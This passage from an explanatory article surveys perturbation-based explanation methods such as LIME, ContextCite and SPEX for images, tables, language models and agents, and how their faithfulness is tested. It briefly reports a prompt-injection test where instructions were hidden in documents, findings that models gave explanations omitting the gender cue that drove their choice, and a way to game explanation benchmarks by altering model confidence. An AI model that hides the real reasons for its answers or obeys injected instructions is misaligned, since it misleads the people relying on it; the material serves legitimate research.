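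| People's average rating, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 3.01 | 1.99 | 3.25 | 2.59 |

SAM's clearest advantage is in the first row, though this may be partly because its explanations are larger. Watershed did slightly better when only the highlighted area remained, and both Watershed and SLIC did better on gradual deletion. The gradual deletion result is odd, because three other variants of LIME got the best scores in the comparison, between 0.44 and 0.50, with SAM's segments. Repeated runs were almost equally stable with every division.

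The ratings came from 87 people, who each judged explanations of 20 photographs. SAM's explanations received 60% of the top ratings, so people evidently like to see whole objects highlighted. But Knab and colleagues acknowledge that an intuitive explanation may not reflect how the model works. They also say conventional algorithms may work better where finding meaningful features takes specialist knowledge.

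In *Explain Any Concept*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2023) combine SAM's segments with Shapley values. To save time, they estimate these values with a small surrogate network that reuses the final layer of the model being explained, so this faster version needs access to the model's internals. They report better insertion and deletion results than pixel- and superpixel-based methods. However, their method differs from LIME in its segments, scoring formula and surrogate, so we can't tell from comparing the two how much the segments contributed.

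Objects are also a coarse unit, so a single weight for a dog doesn't show whether the classifier used its ears or its fur. Sun and colleagues describe a trade-off for superpixels, in which larger ones make explanations more complete and readable but less accurate. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Segment Anything Model for Vision and Beyond* (2023), Sun and colleagues' method could also be misapplied to medical images, explaining them with unrelated concepts such as cats or trains.

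### How tables lose information

Dividing a numerical column into ranges hides the differences within each range, and the mask then hides the differences between all the ranges coded as 0. These losses multiply across columns. Suppose a table has 12 numerical columns, each cut at its quartiles. There are 4<sup>12</sup> (about 16.8 million) combinations of ranges, but only 2<sup>12</sup> = 4,096 masks. The all-zero mask stands for 3<sup>12</sup> = 531,441 combinations, and the model's predictions for them may differ greatly.

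Quartiles depend only on how the data are spread, so a cut can easily miss the point where the model's output changes. Sokol and Flach compare using the same ranges for every row to dividing one photograph into superpixels and reusing those superpixels on other photographs. Shared ranges make it easier to compare explanations for different people, but explaining one person's prediction requires cuts that fit the model's behaviour near that person's data.

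They therefore recommend choosing the cuts with a decision tree, which looks for regions with similar outputs. To measure this similarity for labels, they use the Gini impurity, the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over all labels, where *p* is a label's share of the region. For the applicant aged 33, two of the nine ages in the range got a different label from the others, so if all ages are equally common, the impurity is

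(2/9)(7/9) + (7/9)(2/9) ≈ 0.35

A cut at age 30 would reduce it to zero on both sides. For numerical outputs, they use the average squared distance from the region's mean.

Sokol and Flach tested quartiles and trees on four datasets covering wine, breast cancer, house prices and diabetes. The trees produced more uniform regions and needed fewer of them. A tree needed 80 regions to beat the quartiles' 441 on the house price data, and 224 to beat their 428 on the diabetes data.

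Most of the quartile regions contained only one row, though, because the housing dataset has 506 rows and the diabetes dataset 442. A region with one row is perfectly uniform by definition. The diabetes tree had only about two rows per region. The researchers also measured the trees on the rows used to build them, and used the datasets' own outcomes instead of a black-box model's predictions. The experiment supports trees as a more efficient way to divide a table, but it doesn't test whether the resulting explanations are more faithful.

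### Adding ranges can reverse a weight

Even when the ranges fit the model perfectly, their number can change the explanation. Suppose a credit model uses only income and age, and its output depends only on whether each is in the applicant's own range:

| Mask (income, age) | Model's output |
|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.9 |
| (1, 0) | 0.4 |
| (0, 1) | 0.1 |
| (0, 0) | 0.6 |

These are the same outputs as in the film review, so if all four masks are equally common, income gets a weight of 0.30 and age gets 0.00. The masks are equally common when each column has two ranges and the explainer draws both ranges equally often.

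Now keep the applicant's ranges as they are, but split the rest of each column in two. The nine combinations of ranges give the four masks in the ratio 1 : 2 : 2 : 4, a case that Sokol and Flach use in their analysis of least squares. Because the two columns are drawn independently, each weight is the average output inside the applicant's range minus the average outside it:

income: (1 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.4)/3 − (2 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.6)/6 ≈ 0.13

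age: (1 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.1)/3 − (2 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.6)/6 ≈ −0.17

The model gives exactly the same outputs as before, but the applicant's age now appears to count against them. More ranges push both weights down further:

| Ranges per column | Ratio of the four masks | Weight of income | Weight of age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 : 1 : 1 : 1 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 1 : 2 : 2 : 4 | 0.13 | −0.17 |
| 4 | 1 : 3 : 3 : 9 | 0.05 | −0.25 |
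| 10 | 1 : 9 : 9 : 81 | −0.10 | −0.40 |

This is caused by the same interaction as in the film review. Being in the applicant's age range raises the output if income is also in the applicant's range, and lowers it otherwise. With more ranges, the explainer draws the applicant's income range less often, so the negative effect outweighs the positive one.

LIME's default kernel makes the change smaller, but age still gets +0.11 with two ranges and −0.16 with four. LIME's library draws ranges according to how common they are in the training data, so splitting only the ranges the applicant isn't in would have no effect. But switching from quartiles to tenths would affect the result, because the applicant's range would then contain a tenth of the data instead of a quarter.

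Sokol and Flach point out that someone could use such effects to manipulate an explanation with a valid set of ranges. In this example, five ranges per column would give income a weight of exactly zero. Inputs with a mask of all zeros can also affect the weights, because LIME's surrogate has an intercept (*w*<sub>0</sub>). With three ranges, raising the output for (0, 0) from 0.6 to 0.8 would change the weight of age from −0.17 to −0.30. Sokol and Flach argue that such inputs can't affect the weights, but this is true only if the surrogate has no intercept.

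### Components that depend on each other

Neighbouring patches, words and ranges are often closely related, and a linear surrogate can misrepresent their effect. Suppose a classifier recognises a dog as long as any part of its face is visible. If all perturbed images count equally, the weights shrink as the face is divided into more patches. An undivided face gets a weight of 1, two halves get 0.50 each, and five patches get 0.06 each, or 0.31 in total. The weights shrink in the same way when an inpainting network can restore an object from any remaining patch.

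LIME gave the same small weight to each patch in a group that a model needs all together, and a reader can't tell from those weights whether every patch is necessary or any one is enough. Merging related components avoids this problem and suits columns such as latitude and longitude, which people usually think of as one location. The reader can then see the total effect of the merged component, but no longer what each part contributes. Explaining the input once with the parts merged and once with them separate shows both.

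### Who should choose the division?

An algorithm can divide thousands of inputs by the same method, and nobody can adjust the boundaries to suit a particular result. Sokol and Flach understand why explainers rely on automatic divisions, since a meaningful division may be unique to a single input, but they warn against using automatic ones without studying how they behave. A developer knows how the data were prepared and can often choose better divisions, but may also have a reason to hide something.

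The people who use an explanation know which distinctions matter to them, and one group's needs can be the opposite of another's. Zytek and colleagues found that instructors of online courses preferred broad concepts, such as "participation", to separate counts of videos and forum posts. Clinicians who predicted complications after heart surgery, however, found some summary figures harder to interpret than the original signals.

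*LIMEcraft* (2021) lets users draw the superpixels by hand, and reports that automatic segmentation does worse than expert-assisted segmentation when a feature is noisy or partly covered. *SAM 3* (2025), a newer version of Meta's model, finds every object that matches a short phrase such as "yellow school bus", so a user could define the components by naming them.

The weakness of this approach is that people mostly test what they already suspect. Few people who ask why a page was classified as an invoice would think to draw a box around an identification code. It makes sense to start with an automatic division that covers the whole input, then let users add or split components to answer their own questions. If they settle on the division before seeing any weights, they can't keep changing it until the explanation looks right.

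### What a reader needs to know

An explanation should come with enough detail for someone else to reproduce its components. For an image, that means the algorithm that divided it into patches, the algorithm's settings and the number of patches. For a text, it means the unit it was divided into, any words removed in advance, and whether repeated words count as one component. For a table, it means the cut-offs between ranges and how often the explainer drew each range.

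An explanation's author should also list the other divisions they tried and say which findings held up. Claims about the same part of the input can be compared across divisions, but weights can't be compared directly, because a component's weight changes with its size. In the credit example, the claim that "this income range counts in the applicant's favour" holds with two, three or four ranges per column but fails with ten. The author should therefore report that the effect of income depends on age, instead of giving a single weight.

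When two ways of dividing the input give different explanations of a specific part, one can test that part more directly, without relying on either division. If the OCR-box explanation highlights an identification code but the superpixel explanation doesn't, one can cover only the code and see whether the prediction changes.

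## How are these methods applied to large language models?

A large language model returns text instead of a score for a fixed class, so to explain its output with a method like LIME, we need a way to turn each answer into a number. The prompt can also contain whole documents, so we need to perturb larger components than single words. The rest of the procedure stays the same.

Much of this work concerns the *context*, meaning the documents or other information that accompany a question. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) defines *context attribution* as finding the parts of the context that led a model to make a statement. This differs from ordinary citation because a document can support a statement without having influenced the model. The model can also misread a document and, as a result, make a statement that the document doesn't support.

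### One fact in two passages

Suppose a prompt asks when a museum opened and contains three passages. Passages 1 and 2 both give the year 1974, and passage 3 describes the café. Suppose also that the model answers "1974" with a probability of 0.9 if at least one of the first two passages is present, and 0.1 if both are missing.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove one passage at a time | 0 for every passage |
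| Linear surrogate, all eight masks weighted equally | 0.4 each for passages 1 and 2, 0 for passage 3 |
| The same surrogate with a term for the pair | 0.8 each for passages 1 and 2, −0.8 for the pair, 0 for passage 3 |
| Passages 1 and 2 merged into one component | 0.8 for the merged passages, 0 for passage 3 |
| Anchors | "passage 1 is present" or "passage 2 is present" |

When two passages contain the same information, removing one passage at a time, known as *leave-one-out*, makes it look as if the model ignored the context. This method tests only whether the answer would change if that one passage were missing. Random masks sometimes remove both passages, so the linear surrogate gives each of them half the credit. An interaction term for the pair shows that a second copy adds nothing once the first is there. An anchor includes only one of the two passages.

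The surrogate's weights shrink as more passages repeat the same information, just as they did with more patches of the dog's face. When five passages contain the year, each gets a weight of only 0.05. We would expect only one in 32 random masks to remove all five. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect a linear surrogate to become unreliable when many sources contain the same information.

Real documents often repeat facts. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined 145 questions about single pages, and for 30 of them the relevant fact appeared more than once. A procedure that builds test questions by masking parts of a page kept 68% of the questions whose fact appeared once, but only 37% of those whose fact was repeated. Tests built this way therefore make repetition look rarer than it is.

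### Turning an answer into a number

If users can see the probabilities a model assigns to tokens (the words and word fragments it reads and writes), an explainer can measure how likely the original answer is under each changed prompt. The model processes the changed prompt followed by the original answer, and the explainer adds up the log probabilities of the answer's tokens. This takes one pass through the model for each changed prompt and involves no random sampling, because the model doesn't write a new answer.

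ContextCite converts the probability *p* to log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), because probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, while a linear surrogate's predictions can. On this scale, a fall from 0.9 to 0.1 counts as 4.4 and a fall from 0.999 to 0.99 counts as 2.3. A sentence can therefore get a large weight even if the model would almost certainly give the same answer without it. The probability also depends on the answer's wording. Removing the instruction "Answer in one short sentence" could make the original answer much less likely, even though the model would still say 1974.

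Many commercial models return only text. For these, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, compare the new answer with the original one. Suppose the original answer was "The museum opened in 1974":

| New answer | Original words that reappear | Same year? |
|---|---|---|
| It has welcomed visitors since 1974. | 1 of 5 | yes |
| The museum opened in 1975. | 4 of 5 | no |
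| The passages don't give a date. | 1 of 5 | no |

Counting shared words ranks an answer with the wrong year above a correct paraphrase. Monteiro Paes and colleagues instead tried measures of meaning, including BERTScore, which matches words by their embeddings, and an entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another. A language model could also act as a judge and check only the year, but it would then miss any other change in the answer.

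For a small summarisation model, explanations based on probabilities did well on all three evaluation measures. Of the methods that don't need probabilities, BERTScore gave the most similar results. But in a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, significantly more people thought the BERTScore explanations captured how the model produced its summary. They judged by eye, so the survey shows which explanations looked convincing, and those may not be the ones that describe the model best.

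To find the source of one statement in a long answer, ContextCite measures the probability of that statement given the changed prompt and the earlier part of the answer. Because the earlier part is left unchanged, it can hide the source. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." ContextCite may find no source in the context for the second sentence, because the model can still work out the age from the first.

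### How few queries can be enough?

LIME's default of 5,000 queries per text is impractical for a large model with a long prompt. ContextCite can work with 32:

1. Split the context into sentences.
2. Keep each sentence with probability one half and delete the rest.
3. Compute the log odds of the original answer, or of one statement in it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 32 results, then fit a linear surrogate with the Lasso. Its weights are the sentences' scores.

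ContextCite has no proximity kernel, so its scores describe how much a sentence matters when about half of the context is missing. In one example, 32 queries are enough for a context of 98 sentences, because only a few of the sentences affect the answer. In theory, the number of queries the Lasso needs grows in proportion to *k* log *d*, where *k* is the number of sentences that affect the answer and *d* is the total number of sentences. ContextCite can reuse the same 32 queries for every statement in the answer.

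Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, two small models from 2024. They deleted the sentences each method scored highest and measured how far the probability of the original statement fell. With 32 queries, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention, gradients and a measure of text similarity. Attention did almost as well on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini. This test favours methods that learn from deletions, so it doesn't show whether attention or gradients capture something else. KernelSHAP also learns from deletions, but the sentences it found were less influential than ContextCite's, especially with few queries.

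The same researchers hid instructions in documents, an attack called *prompt injection*, to test whether ContextCite could find them. It gave the hidden instruction the highest score more than 95% of the time, although two of the test sets had only 20 and 22 examples. In one apparent failure, Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about Tupper Lake in New York, and ContextCite gave the highest score to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire. The model refused to discuss that subject even without the injected text, so ContextCite may well have been right.

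Monteiro Paes and colleagues' version of LIME stays closer to the original prompt by removing only a few components at a time. It is called C-LIME, the same name as Agarwal and colleagues' method for numerical data. The number of queries is proportional to the number of components, so they keep it low by starting with sentences and dividing only the most important ones into phrases or words.

Suppose a prompt has 40 sentences of 20 words and the explainer makes ten queries per component. Explaining all 800 words at once would take 8,000 queries. Explaining the 40 sentences first takes 400. Dividing the top three sentences into words then gives 37 + 60 = 97 components, which take another 970 queries.

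They compared C-LIME with three other methods by removing the most important 20% of the tokens step by step and measuring how much the output changed. Higher scores are better, but only scores in the same row are comparable:

| Task and model | C-LIME | Local Shapley values | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM news summaries, DistilBART | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| XSUM news summaries, Flan-UL2 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
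| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, DistilBART | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, Flan-UL2 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| Questions about a paragraph, Flan-T5-Large | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.4 |

The local Shapley values are calculated using only combinations of neighbouring components, and PartitionSHAP, the SHAP library's default for text, gives whole groups of tokens the same score. Monteiro Paes and colleagues say C-LIME consistently beat the other methods, but local Shapley values did better in the third row. Leave-one-out, the simplest method, beat PartitionSHAP in three of the five tests. All three language models are old, and the largest has 20 billion parameters.

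Removing only a few components at a time also limits what an explainer can find. If a fact appears in four places and the explainer never removes more than three of them at once, the answer may never change.

Running the removals on a smaller model also saves money. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates leave-one-out scores this way, but the scores became less faithful to the original model as the substitute got smaller. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how many calls it takes to approximate all the leave-one-out scores at once. However, even exact leave-one-out scores would be zero for both passages about the museum.

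### Which passages work together?

Adding a term for every possible group of passages isn't practical, because 100 passages form 4,950 pairs and over 75 million groups of five.

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, look for the few groups that matter without testing each one. They use a Fourier transform, which writes the model's output as a sum of terms. In the museum example, let *a* be +1 if passage 1 is present and −1 if it is absent, and let *b* do the same for passage 2. The output is then

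*f* = 0.7 + 0.2*a* + 0.2*b* − 0.2*ab*

This gives 0.9 if either passage is present and 0.1 if neither is. The negative last term indicates redundancy. A positive term would mean the passages have more effect together than separately.

To find the important terms, SPEX flips some components in the masks, removing those that were kept and restoring those that were removed. A term changes sign only if it contains an odd number of the flipped components, so each pattern of flips gives a clue about which components the term contains. SPEX takes its patterns from an error-correcting code, which is designed to protect messages against noise, so it can identify a term even when some clues are wrong. It also groups the terms so that many groups contain only one large term.

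SPEX needs about 20,000 queries for 100 components. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces this roughly tenfold. The paper reports that when a group of components matters, its smaller subgroups usually matter too. Boosted trees learn such patterns well, so ProxySPEX trains them to predict the language model's output on random masks, then extracts the interactions from the trees.

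SPEX predicted the output on new random masks up to 20% better than linear surrogates did, and ProxySPEX did 15% to 25% better. The language models in these tests were mostly small Llama 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

The advantage of modelling interactions depends on the number of queries. With about 5,300 queries for 100 components, SPEX found more influential components than the Lasso on only one of four datasets, while ProxySPEX did better than the Lasso on all four. The smallest budget in the comparison was about 1,300 queries for 100 components, so the results don't show whether modelling interactions would help with the 32 queries that ContextCite uses.

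Interactions between words can explain errors that single words can't. Kang and colleagues altered the trolley problem so that the trolley heads away from the five people on the track, which leaves no good reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, still gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error mostly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX showed that these two words, in combination with "pulling" and "lever", pushed the model towards the wrong answer. This suggests the model was answering the famous version of the problem.

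### When the model can answer without the passage

If a model knows from its training when the museum opened, removing both passages barely lowers the probability of "1974", even if the model took the year from the context. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested whether deletion can show where a claim came from. It scored each method by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing one passage at a time scored between 0.541 and 0.667 on six models. ContextCite, with 64 queries per claim, scored 0.507 on Qwen2.5-7B, which is indistinguishable from chance.

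These results don't contradict Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests, which measured how well ContextCite predicts the effect of deletions. Deletion shows whether the model needed a passage. If a model has the same fact in its context and its memory, it can do without one as long as it has the other.

An explainer can make retrieved passages look almost unnecessary if it deletes them all, or essential if it replaces them with irrelevant text. In an experiment from *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), a model answered 83.7% of questions correctly without any passages, about six percentage points more than with the passages a search system had found. When given three true but irrelevant passages, it declined to answer all 147 questions because its instructions said to answer only from the context. The prompt without passages also had different instructions, so the passages account for only part of the difference.

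### Rewriting a concept instead of deleting text

Deleting one sentence can change the meaning of another. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the second sentence, "He" refers to John. A language model can avoid this problem by rewriting the whole text.

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, use rewriting to check whether the reasons a model gives for its answers are the ones that affect them. Their components are concepts, such as a job candidate's age, and GPT-4o serves as the reverse map:

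1. GPT-4o lists the concepts in a question and plausible alternative values.
2. It rewrites the question to change or remove one concept while keeping everything else the same.
3. The model under study answers each version 50 times and explains its answers.
4. A statistical model estimates how much each change affects the answers, pooling information from similar concepts in other questions.
5. The researchers compare these effects with how often the explanations mention each concept.

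They measure the effect of a change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and original distributions of answers. For example, they asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was more qualified to be a nurse. It chose candidate B, a woman, 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders, it chose candidate A, now the woman, 70% of the time. The divergence is

0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74) ≈ 0.42

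Gender clearly affected the choice, but none of the explanations mentioned it.

The overall score is the correlation between the concepts' effects and how often the explanations mention them, with 1 as a perfect match. The 90% credible intervals are in brackets:

| Model | Questions about social bias | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
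| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

GPT-3.5, the oldest model, scored highest on both sets. But each set had only 30 questions and the intervals overlap widely, so this is weak evidence that its explanations are more faithful. All three models date from 2024 or earlier.

Removing a concept from a question can reveal different behaviour than changing it. One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale and asks who is incompetent. All three models almost always answered that this was undetermined. When the men's wealth was left out, both GPT models often chose the man who had asked for help. Mentioning wealth had apparently made them more cautious. When the men's wealth was swapped instead, the GPT models became more likely to choose the man asking for help, who was now rich. Their explanations never mentioned wealth as a reason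 in either case.

The method depends on GPT-4o to rewrite the questions and identify the concepts an explanation mentions, and GPT-4o sometimes makes mistakes. Matton and colleagues also say the method can fail when concepts are correlated, and they suggest changing several concepts at once.

### Reasoning models and agents

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. If a step repeats a fact from the prompt, removing the fact from the prompt may have little effect as long as the step remains. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the steps as components too. Its method, AttriCoT, removes each prompt sentence and each step one at a time and measures the change in the average log probability of every later step and of the answer. With 5 sentences in the prompt and 45 units of output, 50 removals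 give scores for 1,215 pairs of earlier and later units.

AttriCoT fits a linear model to these results. By default, the model has as many unknowns as there are distinct measurements, so without the optional Lasso penalty, each weight equals the drop caused by removing one unit. This version therefore misses a repeated step, just as leave-one-out misses the repeated year. A second version also removes random pairs of units.

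Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on four open reasoning models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its scores on a removal test were up to 15–30% higher than those of Thought Anchors, an earlier masking method, depending on the model. They were up to 70–165% higher than those of methods that prompt a language model to identify the important steps. AttriCoT needs access to probabilities, so it can't explain a model that returns only text. It also can't show what the model would have written if a step had been missing. Finding that out requires having the model generate the rest of its reasoning again, which takes much more computation.

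The same choice arises for agents, which carry out tasks by using tools such as search engines. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) divides an agent's history into single observations and actions, while *AgentSHAP* (2025) estimates Shapley values for the tools. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) changes one step and reruns the later steps many times, which gives a distribution of outcomes. It also resamples a decision without changing anything else, to measure how much the outcome depends on chance at that step. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes another method, which replaces a suspect step in a failed task with a workable alternative and checks whether the task then succeeds.

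Such tests need many runs when outcomes are random. If an agent succeeds half the time, 50 runs give its success rate with a standard error of about 7 percentage points. To detect, at two standard errors, a step that changes the rate by 5 points, we would need about 800 runs with the step and 800 without it. Randomness also weakens the guarantees of Shapley values, which assume deterministic outputs, as *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) points out. For example, two identical passages should receive equal credit, but they can get different scores if the explainer samples a new answer for every query.

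Scoring a fixed action by its probability avoids this randomness, but processing long conversations still takes a lot of computation. In *Tokengeist* (2026), each ContextCite explanation took 64 passes over the whole conversation, compared with one for methods based on attention.

An action can also need more than one explanation. Suppose an agent refunds order 4821. The company's refund policy may explain why it used the refund tool, while the customer's message explains the order number. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) therefore requires the auditor to first specify which question the explanation should answer. An explainer with access to token probabilities could also score the tool name and the order number separately.

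## How can one tell whether such an explanation is faithful and useful?

Faithfulness and usefulness need separate tests. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the black-box model does, and useful if it helps someone do something, such as predict the model's next output or notice a fault. A printout of every weight in a neural network is perfectly faithful, but nobody can use it. A heatmap that highlights a dog's ears will satisfy most people, even if the classifier relied on the grass.

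Researchers have not settled on a standard for judging whether an explanation is faithful or useful. Knab and colleagues found no public code for about half of the LIME variants they surveyed, and many papers compared a new variant only with the original LIME. User surveys also differed in size and in the tasks they gave people.

### Recovering features known in advance

The simplest test of fidelity uses a model whose important features we already know. In the LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees on reviews of books and DVDs, limiting each prediction to at most ten words. They then used LIME to pick ten words per review and measured *recall*, the share of the words the model used that appeared in the explanation. LIME's average recall was above 90% for both types of model on both sets of reviews.

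A greedy method, which removes the most influential word at each step until the prediction changes, did much worse on the decision trees. Changing one word often doesn't affect a tree's prediction, for the same reason that hiding one value in "1 OR 1" doesn't affect the result.

Recall penalises only omissions. If a tree used four words in a review, an explanation with those four and six irrelevant ones would still score 100%. Recall also ignores the size and sign of the weights. These models took words as their input features, so LIME's components matched the models' features exactly. The result is good evidence that LIME can find the right words in this easy case, but it doesn't cover models that compute with embeddings, where nobody has a list of the right words to compare with.

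### Checking the surrogate on fresh samples

For models without a known answer, we can compare the surrogate's outputs with the black-box model's on newly drawn perturbed inputs. Reusing the inputs that LIME fitted the surrogate to can make it look more faithful than it is. With 50 adjustable numbers and 50 perturbed inputs, a linear surrogate can usually match every output exactly, even if the outputs are random.

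The score also depends on how much weight each input gets. For "This movie is not bad", with the same black-box model, the surrogate's *R*² is 0.26 if all four texts are weighted equally and 0.71 with the kernel weights used earlier. The second score is higher because the kernel gives almost no weight to the text on which the surrogate makes its largest error.

*MaNtLE* (Menon, Zaman and Srivastava, 2023) instead treats the explanation as a rule, applies it to a set of inputs, and counts how often the resulting label matches the classifier's. The paper's model, also called MaNtLE, is a language model trained to describe classifiers in plain English. By this measure, it was on average 37% more faithful than LIME and 11% more faithful than Anchors. But the comparison allowed at most 15 queries to the classifier, which left LIME with one perturbation per example. In a later comparison on income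 data, which lifted this restriction on LIME and gave MaNtLE more examples, the two did about equally well.

### Deletion and insertion scores

Deletion and insertion tests, like the ones on scanned pages, check whether an explanation ranks the components correctly. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, give the two most widely used scores. For a text with *L* words, *comprehensiveness* is

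*κ* = [1/(*L* + 1)] × Σ [*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without its *l* top words)]

and *sufficiency* is

*σ* = [1/(*L* + 1)] × Σ [*f*(*x*) − *f*(only the *l* top words of *x*)]

where both sums run from *l* = 0 to *L*. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are better, so Zhou and Shah combine them as *κ* − *σ*.

In the film review, only "not" and "bad" can change, so *L* = 2. If the explanation ranks "not" first, deletion takes the output from 0.9 to 0.1 and then to 0.6, which gives *κ* = (0 + 0.8 + 0.3)/3 ≈ 0.37. Insertion starts at 0.6, falls to 0.4 and ends at 0.9, so *σ* = (0.3 + 0.5 + 0)/3 ≈ 0.27. The combined score is +0.10, compared with −0.10 if the explanation ranks "bad" first.

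LIME's order, with "not" ahead of "bad", scores higher on the test. But the test compares only rankings, and neither ranking shows that the two words work together. An explanation can therefore get a perfect score without showing this interaction, which is the most important fact about this prediction.

Zhou and Shah scored several methods on film-review sentences, using a sentiment classifier built on the language model RoBERTa:

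| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 |
| Gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 | 0.218 |
| Occlusion, one word at a time | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.469 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 0.481 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 |
| Direct search for the best score | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 |

### Is the test circular?

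A deletion test favours methods that learn from deletions, such as ContextCite and LIME, and this may be the only reason LIME scores higher than the gradient methods in the table.

Zhou and Shah prove that the choice of test can decide in advance which explanation method scores best. Occlusion ranks words by how much the model's output drops when each word is deleted alone, so no method can beat it on a test that compares rankings with those same drops.

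For the last row of the table, Zhou and Shah searched for the ranking with the best combined score, keeping the 100 most promising partial rankings at each step. They ask why one should use LIME instead of this search if the score measures quality. Such a search could exploit quirks of the score, but its rankings also did well on average on other tests, including some with known answers, and Zhou and Shah found no strong evidence that it was exploiting the model. This is reassuring about the score, though the case study covers only one classifier and one dataset.

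*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) gives a stronger reason for doubt. It describes a way to raise both scores by manipulating the model's confidence, without changing its predictions or the explanations. Suppose a model is 80% confident in its label for a full text, 70% for the explanation's words alone and 40% for the remaining words. Someone could alter the model to output 100% for the explanation's words alone and 0% for the rest. Deleting the explanation's words would then lower the confidence by 80 points instead of 40, and keeping only those words would raise it by 20 points instead of lowering it by 10, even though the explanation is the same. Deletion scores for two models are therefore not comparable, even when the models make the same predictions on every ordinary text.

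*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) defines both scores using a function that replaces the removed text, so the same ranking can get different scores with different replacements. If a classifier reacts to how unusual the altered texts are, LIME's explanation and the test can agree about behaviour that ordinary texts never trigger.

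Whether the circularity is a problem depends on what someone claims for the explanation. Deleting words is the right way to test a claim that deleting them would change this output, provided the masks are new. To test whether LIME finds what the model relies on in ordinary text better than gradients do, one needs a different kind of change, such as natural edits to the sentence or features planted in the training data. Zhou and Shah argue for measuring whether explanations help people with real tasks.

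### Simulated users

Ribeiro and colleagues simulated users with programs before testing people. In one experiment from the LIME paper, they labeled a random quarter of the features untrustworthy and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if removing those features changed it. The simulated user removed the same features from LIME's surrogate and distrusted the prediction if the surrogate's answer changed. LIME beat three alternatives on every classifier, but this is still a deletion test, because removing features also determined which predictions counted as untrustworthy.

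A second experiment avoided that problem by adding ten artificial features that were linked to the class in the training and validation data but not in the test data. The researchers then trained pairs of random forests whose accuracy differed by at most 0.1% on the validation data but by at least 5% on the test data. A simulated user distrusted any artificial feature that appeared in an explanation and chose the forest with fewer untrustworthy predictions. The user chose the better forest more often with LIME's explanations than with the greedy method's. However, the simulated user recognised every artificial feature it saw, and real people might not.

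In the Anchors paper, Ribeiro and colleagues tested how well a simulated user could apply one explanation to new cases from three tabular datasets. Precision is the share of the user's predictions that were right, and coverage is the share of cases for which the user made a prediction. Across these datasets and three types of model, precision was 93% to 100% with anchors, compared with 66% to 81% for a naive user who applied a LIME explanation to every case.

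The naive user never abstained, though, so Ribeiro and colleagues added one who relied on LIME only above a certain predicted probability. They set that threshold with the test data so that LIME's precision matched that of Anchors. The results for neural networks were:

| Dataset | Precision, anchors | Precision, naive LIME | Coverage, anchors | Coverage, LIME with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
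| Income | 95.6% | 79.6% | 7.6% | 17.3% |
| Reoffending | 93.4% | 65.7% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| Loans | 96.7% | 77.0% | 16.6% | 5.4% |

With the threshold, LIME covered more cases than Anchors in five of the nine combinations of dataset and model. But a real user has no way to find the right threshold, which ranged from 67% to 91%, whereas an anchor's conditions show when it applies. A single anchor may still apply to almost nobody. For the network that predicted reoffending, it covered about one person in 90. A varied set of anchors covers more cases. For boosted trees on the same data, ten anchors chosen this way covered about half of them.

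### The original experiments with people

In the best-known human test of LIME, from 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. They used 20 training photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier learned to predict "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture.

They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight were correct, and the two errors were a husky in snow and a wolf without it. The students answered questions about the classifier, saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations, and answered again:

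| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
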